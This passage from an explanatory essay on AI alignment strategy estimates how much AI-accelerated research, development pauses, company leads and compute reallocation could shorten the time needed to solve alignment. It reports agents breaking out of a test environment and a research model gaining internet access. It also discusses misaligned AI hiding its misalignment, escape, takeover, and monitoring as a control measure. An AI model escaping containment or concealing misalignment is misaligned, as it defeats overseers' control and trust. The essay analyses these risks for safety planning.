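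The slip affects the result less than it seems to. If the field has a thousand researchers today, the AI workforce is 40 times as large, and each AI does 15 times as much work as a human researcher. With the exponents that Davidson and Houlden use, 0.3 for extra copies and 0.5 for faster work, alignment research goes about 12 times as fast as today, or 9 times with Finnveden's lower headcount. A month of lead therefore yields about a year of progress at today's pace, or nine months on his count. Both figures assume that the group has other chips for experiments, since running the AI researchers uses all the chips that trained them.

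The 100-token figure matters more, and Finnveden wrote that he "more-or-less made up that number". If the same work took 1,000 tokens, the speedup would fall to 6x if the extra tokens came in parallel streams, and to about 4x if each stream had to be ten times as long. One reader added that an AI this slow would be hard to train for research, because developers would wait much longer to learn whether each attempt had worked.

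Finnveden also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation in four months instead of twelve. Its developers would need 3,000 times the computing power. Running each copy would take about 32 times as much computing power, so they could run about 100 times as many copies. This raises the estimated speedup from 12x to about 47x.

These are estimates of how much labour the AI could supply, but Finnveden warned that the usable amount could be much smaller. Usable labour is limited to what the AI can do safely, and limited further to what its developers can be confident is safe.

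### When should a developer stop?

A later pause produces more research per month. Under Greenblatt's rule for safety research, a six-month pause produces almost 12 months of alignment work if it starts when AI accelerates AI research by 3x, and about two and a half years if it starts at 15x. Splitting the six months equally between those two points produces 21 months. A later pause also lets researchers experiment on models that are more like the dangerous ones.

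But a developer that waits has to work with more dangerous AI before the extra research exists. Suppose an early pause gives a 50% chance of solving alignment in time, and a late one gives 60% if nothing goes wrong beforehand. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-six chance of losing control before the late pause. Nobody has good values for these probabilities. In one online discussion of slowdowns, a participant argued that people should estimate how much each extra year of lead raises the chance of success, and mentioned an attempt to survey respected thinkers about it.

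The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap recommends stopping when AI has the general capabilities needed for handoff but people can't yet trust it. Greenblatt and Larsen think that beyond this level, human understanding would limit the research. A smarter AI's work would still have to wait for people to check it, so the extra capability would add danger without much progress. Their argument also requires that developers can keep the risk of takeover fairly low up to the stopping point by restricting and monitoring the AI.

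They would stop earlier in some situations. A developer with an unusually long lead would have time to pause once before this level and again on reaching it. A developer with poor security might lose nothing by slowing down early. If Chinese progress came mainly from leaked American models, China would slow down too, and American companies could slow to the pace China could manage by itself.

It is harder to say what a developer should do if it can't keep control of its AI until the planned stopping point. It could stop sooner, but the roadmap guesses that with a lead of only a few months, total risk is lower if the developer accepts some danger early and saves the time for later. This is a gamble, because a developer that loses control early may never get to pause. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in the summer of 2026, before AI had reached the level at which the roadmap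 would pause.

In other situations, the roadmap would have developers build more capable AI before handing over. The AI's limited ability might be slowing the research more than human checking is, or developers might have a method that reliably prevents scheming in stronger models. They might also need particular abilities for a different plan, such as emulating human brains. A safety team may also have no say, if the company's leaders keep training regardless.

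### Eleven days, nine months and ten years

Pauses so far have been short. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

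Proposed delays are much longer. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) assigns a different amount of time to each level of political support. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years (Plan A), the American government one to three years (Plan B), and a leading company's own lead two to nine months (Plan C). In Plan D, a small team with little computing power gets no pause.

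The table puts these delays into the formula, with the worked example's ten years of alignment work and three years of capability progress.

| Delay | Length (D) | Required speedup if capabilities go 2x as fast | Required speedup if capabilities go 10x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.7x | 33x |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 6.5x | 30x |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 6.5x | 30x |
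| Plan C | 2 to 9 months | 6x to 4.4x | 21x to 9.5x |
| Plan B | 1 to 3 years | 4x to 2.2x | 7.7x to 3x |
| Plan A | 10 years | 0.9x | 1x |

The formula also gives the delay that a particular speedup would require. If alignment research and capabilities research both go twice as fast as they would without AI, ten years of alignment work takes five years and the window lasts only one and a half, so developers would need a delay of three and a half years. If alignment research went 12 times as fast, as in the corrected version of Finnveden's estimate, and capabilities research went ten times as fast, a delay of a little over six months would be enough.

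#### Why OpenAI's pauses count for less than the table suggests

The OpenAI rows are generous because they are calculated as if every company had stopped, but OpenAI's competitors carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. For the industry as a whole, D was probably close to zero.

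A pause can also stop alignment research. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. In mid-August, many projects using Astra, its strongest upcoming model, were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order matters more to the formula than the number of days, because a pause adds nothing to D while alignment research is waiting too.

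OpenAI spent much of the time on security. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes training and testing models offline and using the company's strongest models to search for ways out. The pauses may still have been useful practice. Fortune (2026) reported that under OpenAI's new procedures, if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test that set it off. A company that has stopped many individual runs may find it easier to stop all of them.

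#### A delay to 2040

In Plan A, the United States and China agree to ban rapid intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as combining slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. AI keeps improving for much of the decade, so the plan works mostly by lowering C, the rate of capability progress. If three years of capability progress take ten years, C is 0.3, and ten years of alignment work can be done in that time without any speedup.

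In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he thinks three months would be far too short, even with expert-level AI doing the research. An AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this until it is too late, so developers can't count on quick feedback. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Some safety measures will also slow training. He expects all this to take more than a year in total.

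Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment without AI, even in a decade. He finds it plausible that the remaining work would take a few years with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people. Plan A therefore still relies on AI for the research, but gives people years to establish that the AI is trustworthy. It would pause AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s, and would extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

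They put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

An agreement that collapses could leave a shorter window than before, because companies would have kept building data centres. Kokotajlo mentions ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Under Plan A, the countries would destroy any data centres built after the deal if it broke down, and one commenter wanted a full halt to AI development to include a ban on research into better chips. Suppose an agreement lasts three years and the extra chips then raise C from 10 to 30. The rest of the window shrinks from 3.6 months to 1.2, but alignment researchers have already had three extra years. The collapse does most harm to work that has to wait for stronger models, because all of it must be done in the last five weeks.

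### How large are leads now?

Greenblatt's figure of two to nine months for Plan C is an assumption about how far ahead a leading company might be, not a measurement. The later *AI 2040* roadmap assumes one to twelve months.

In the worked example with C = 10, a leader that could turn all of a twelve-month lead into a pause would lower the required speedup from 33x to 7.7x. A one-month lead would lower it only to 26x. A company that intended to hand over to AI would also have to keep some of its lead for after the handover. Reserving one month of a six-month lead would raise the requirement from 12.5x to 14x.

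A lead may last longer than expected, because followers learn from the leader's work and slow down when the leader does. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. A follower might need three months to match a model it can study, but much longer if it has never seen the model.

But the nearest competitor may be another leading company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all keep their newest work private, so outsiders can't reliably say how many months separate them. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) pointed out that a company would also struggle to tell whether another was far ahead. The commenter suggested finding ways to prove a lead without revealing the methods behind it, perhaps combined with enforceable promises to give way to a developer that proved one.

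A lead doesn't automatically shrink when research speeds up. A competitor that follows the same path six months behind still needs six months to reach the point where the leader stopped, even if those months contain years of progress at today's pace. Finnveden adds that the leader has to move as fast as its competitors will when they reach the same level. A careful company that avoids using AI for capabilities research, while its competitors use it freely, could lose its lead before its planned pause.

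#### Theft

Anyone who steals the leader's model catches up at once. Finnveden warned that the careful group would then mainly have helped reckless developers build superintelligence sooner.

Suppose a company in the worked example has a six-month lead and capabilities research goes ten times as fast. The company plans for a 9.6-month window and an alignment speedup of 12.5x. If a competitor steals the model two months into the pause and continues from there, the window closes after about 5.6 months, and alignment researchers have finished less than six of the ten years of work. Finishing by then would have required a 21x speedup from the start.

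Good security wouldn't stop every leak. Finnveden doubted that a company could afford to develop expensive models for long without selling access to them, and releasing a model probably reveals something about how its developers made it. Plan A instead has companies publish almost all their research, because it gets its time from an agreement and doesn't need anyone to stay ahead. One critic of this policy noted that nobody could take the published methods back if it turned out to be a mistake.

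### Moving chips and AI labour to alignment

A pause frees the chips and AI researchers that a company was using for capabilities research. Suppose the company normally gives alignment 5% of its research resources and raises this to 80%, which is 16 times as much. With the exponents used earlier, 16 times the chips alone would make alignment research four times as fast, and 16 times both the chips and the AI labour would make it about nine times as fast.

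If AI had already tripled the pace, a six-month pause would produce a year and a half of alignment work at the usual 5%, six years with the extra chips, and almost 14 years with the extra AI labour too. These estimates treat the company's research as the whole field's and assume that researchers have enough worthwhile experiments to run. Even so, how the company uses its chips during a pause can matter as much as the pause's length.

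Cotra warns that a company loses ground when it moves AI labour away from capabilities. This matters less during a pause, because a company that has paused has already accepted that loss. If it uses the freed chips for alignment, it gives up only what it could have earned by renting them out or serving more customers.

Some of the AI labour could go toward gaining more time. The roadmap suggests having AI develop ways to verify international agreements, help governments limit the spread of dangerous models, and produce demonstrations of risk that might persuade other countries to slow down. If a company used one month of a six-month pause for this work and gained a 20% chance of another year, it would gain an average of 2.4 months in exchange for that one.

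#### Ten people with little support

Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered a company that would do none of this. It is in a great hurry and doesn't take misalignment seriously, but ten of its employees do. They have little influence, so their safety measures must use few resources and not get in anyone's way. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power.

A team of ten is 1% of a research staff of a thousand, but Greenblatt argued for raising the figure to 3% because many of the team's requests would be reasonable on other grounds too. Commenters thought 3% was too high. Rohin Shah started from 1% and lowered it to about 0.3%, since the company would consider the team's work less useful than other research. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI's Superalignment team ever received.

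At a = 0.5, a team with 3% of the chips works about three times as fast as it would with 0.3%. Neither share would let ten people finish ten years of alignment work in a window they can't extend. Shlegeris mostly wants the ten people to make it harder for the AI to escape or do serious damage, and Shah agrees that a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. Shlegeris also suggests that more careful companies that are behind should produce safety research the leader can easily adopt. The ten employees would then spend their time applying that research.

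#### Commercial pressure

A company that pauses still has to pay for its chips. The roadmap predicts that chief executives will push hard to stay ahead of competitors, which makes a long voluntary pause unlikely. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading towards stock market listings, so they may soon have to justify any long pause to shareholders. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. If these applied to every company, companies could pause without falling behind competitors.

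Kokotajlo suggests a rule that would cost companies less. It would require them to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Companies would keep earning money while capabilities research slowed down. If a company now uses half its chips for research, the rule would take away 60% of those chips, and at a = 0.5 its research would go about a third slower. In the worked example at C = 10, the window would lengthen from 3.6 to 5.7 months and the required speedup would fall from 33x to 21x. But if alignment research lost the same share of its chips, it would slow down just as much, and the plan would be no closer to succeeding. The rule would help only if it exempted alignment research or guaranteed it a larger share of the remaining research chips.
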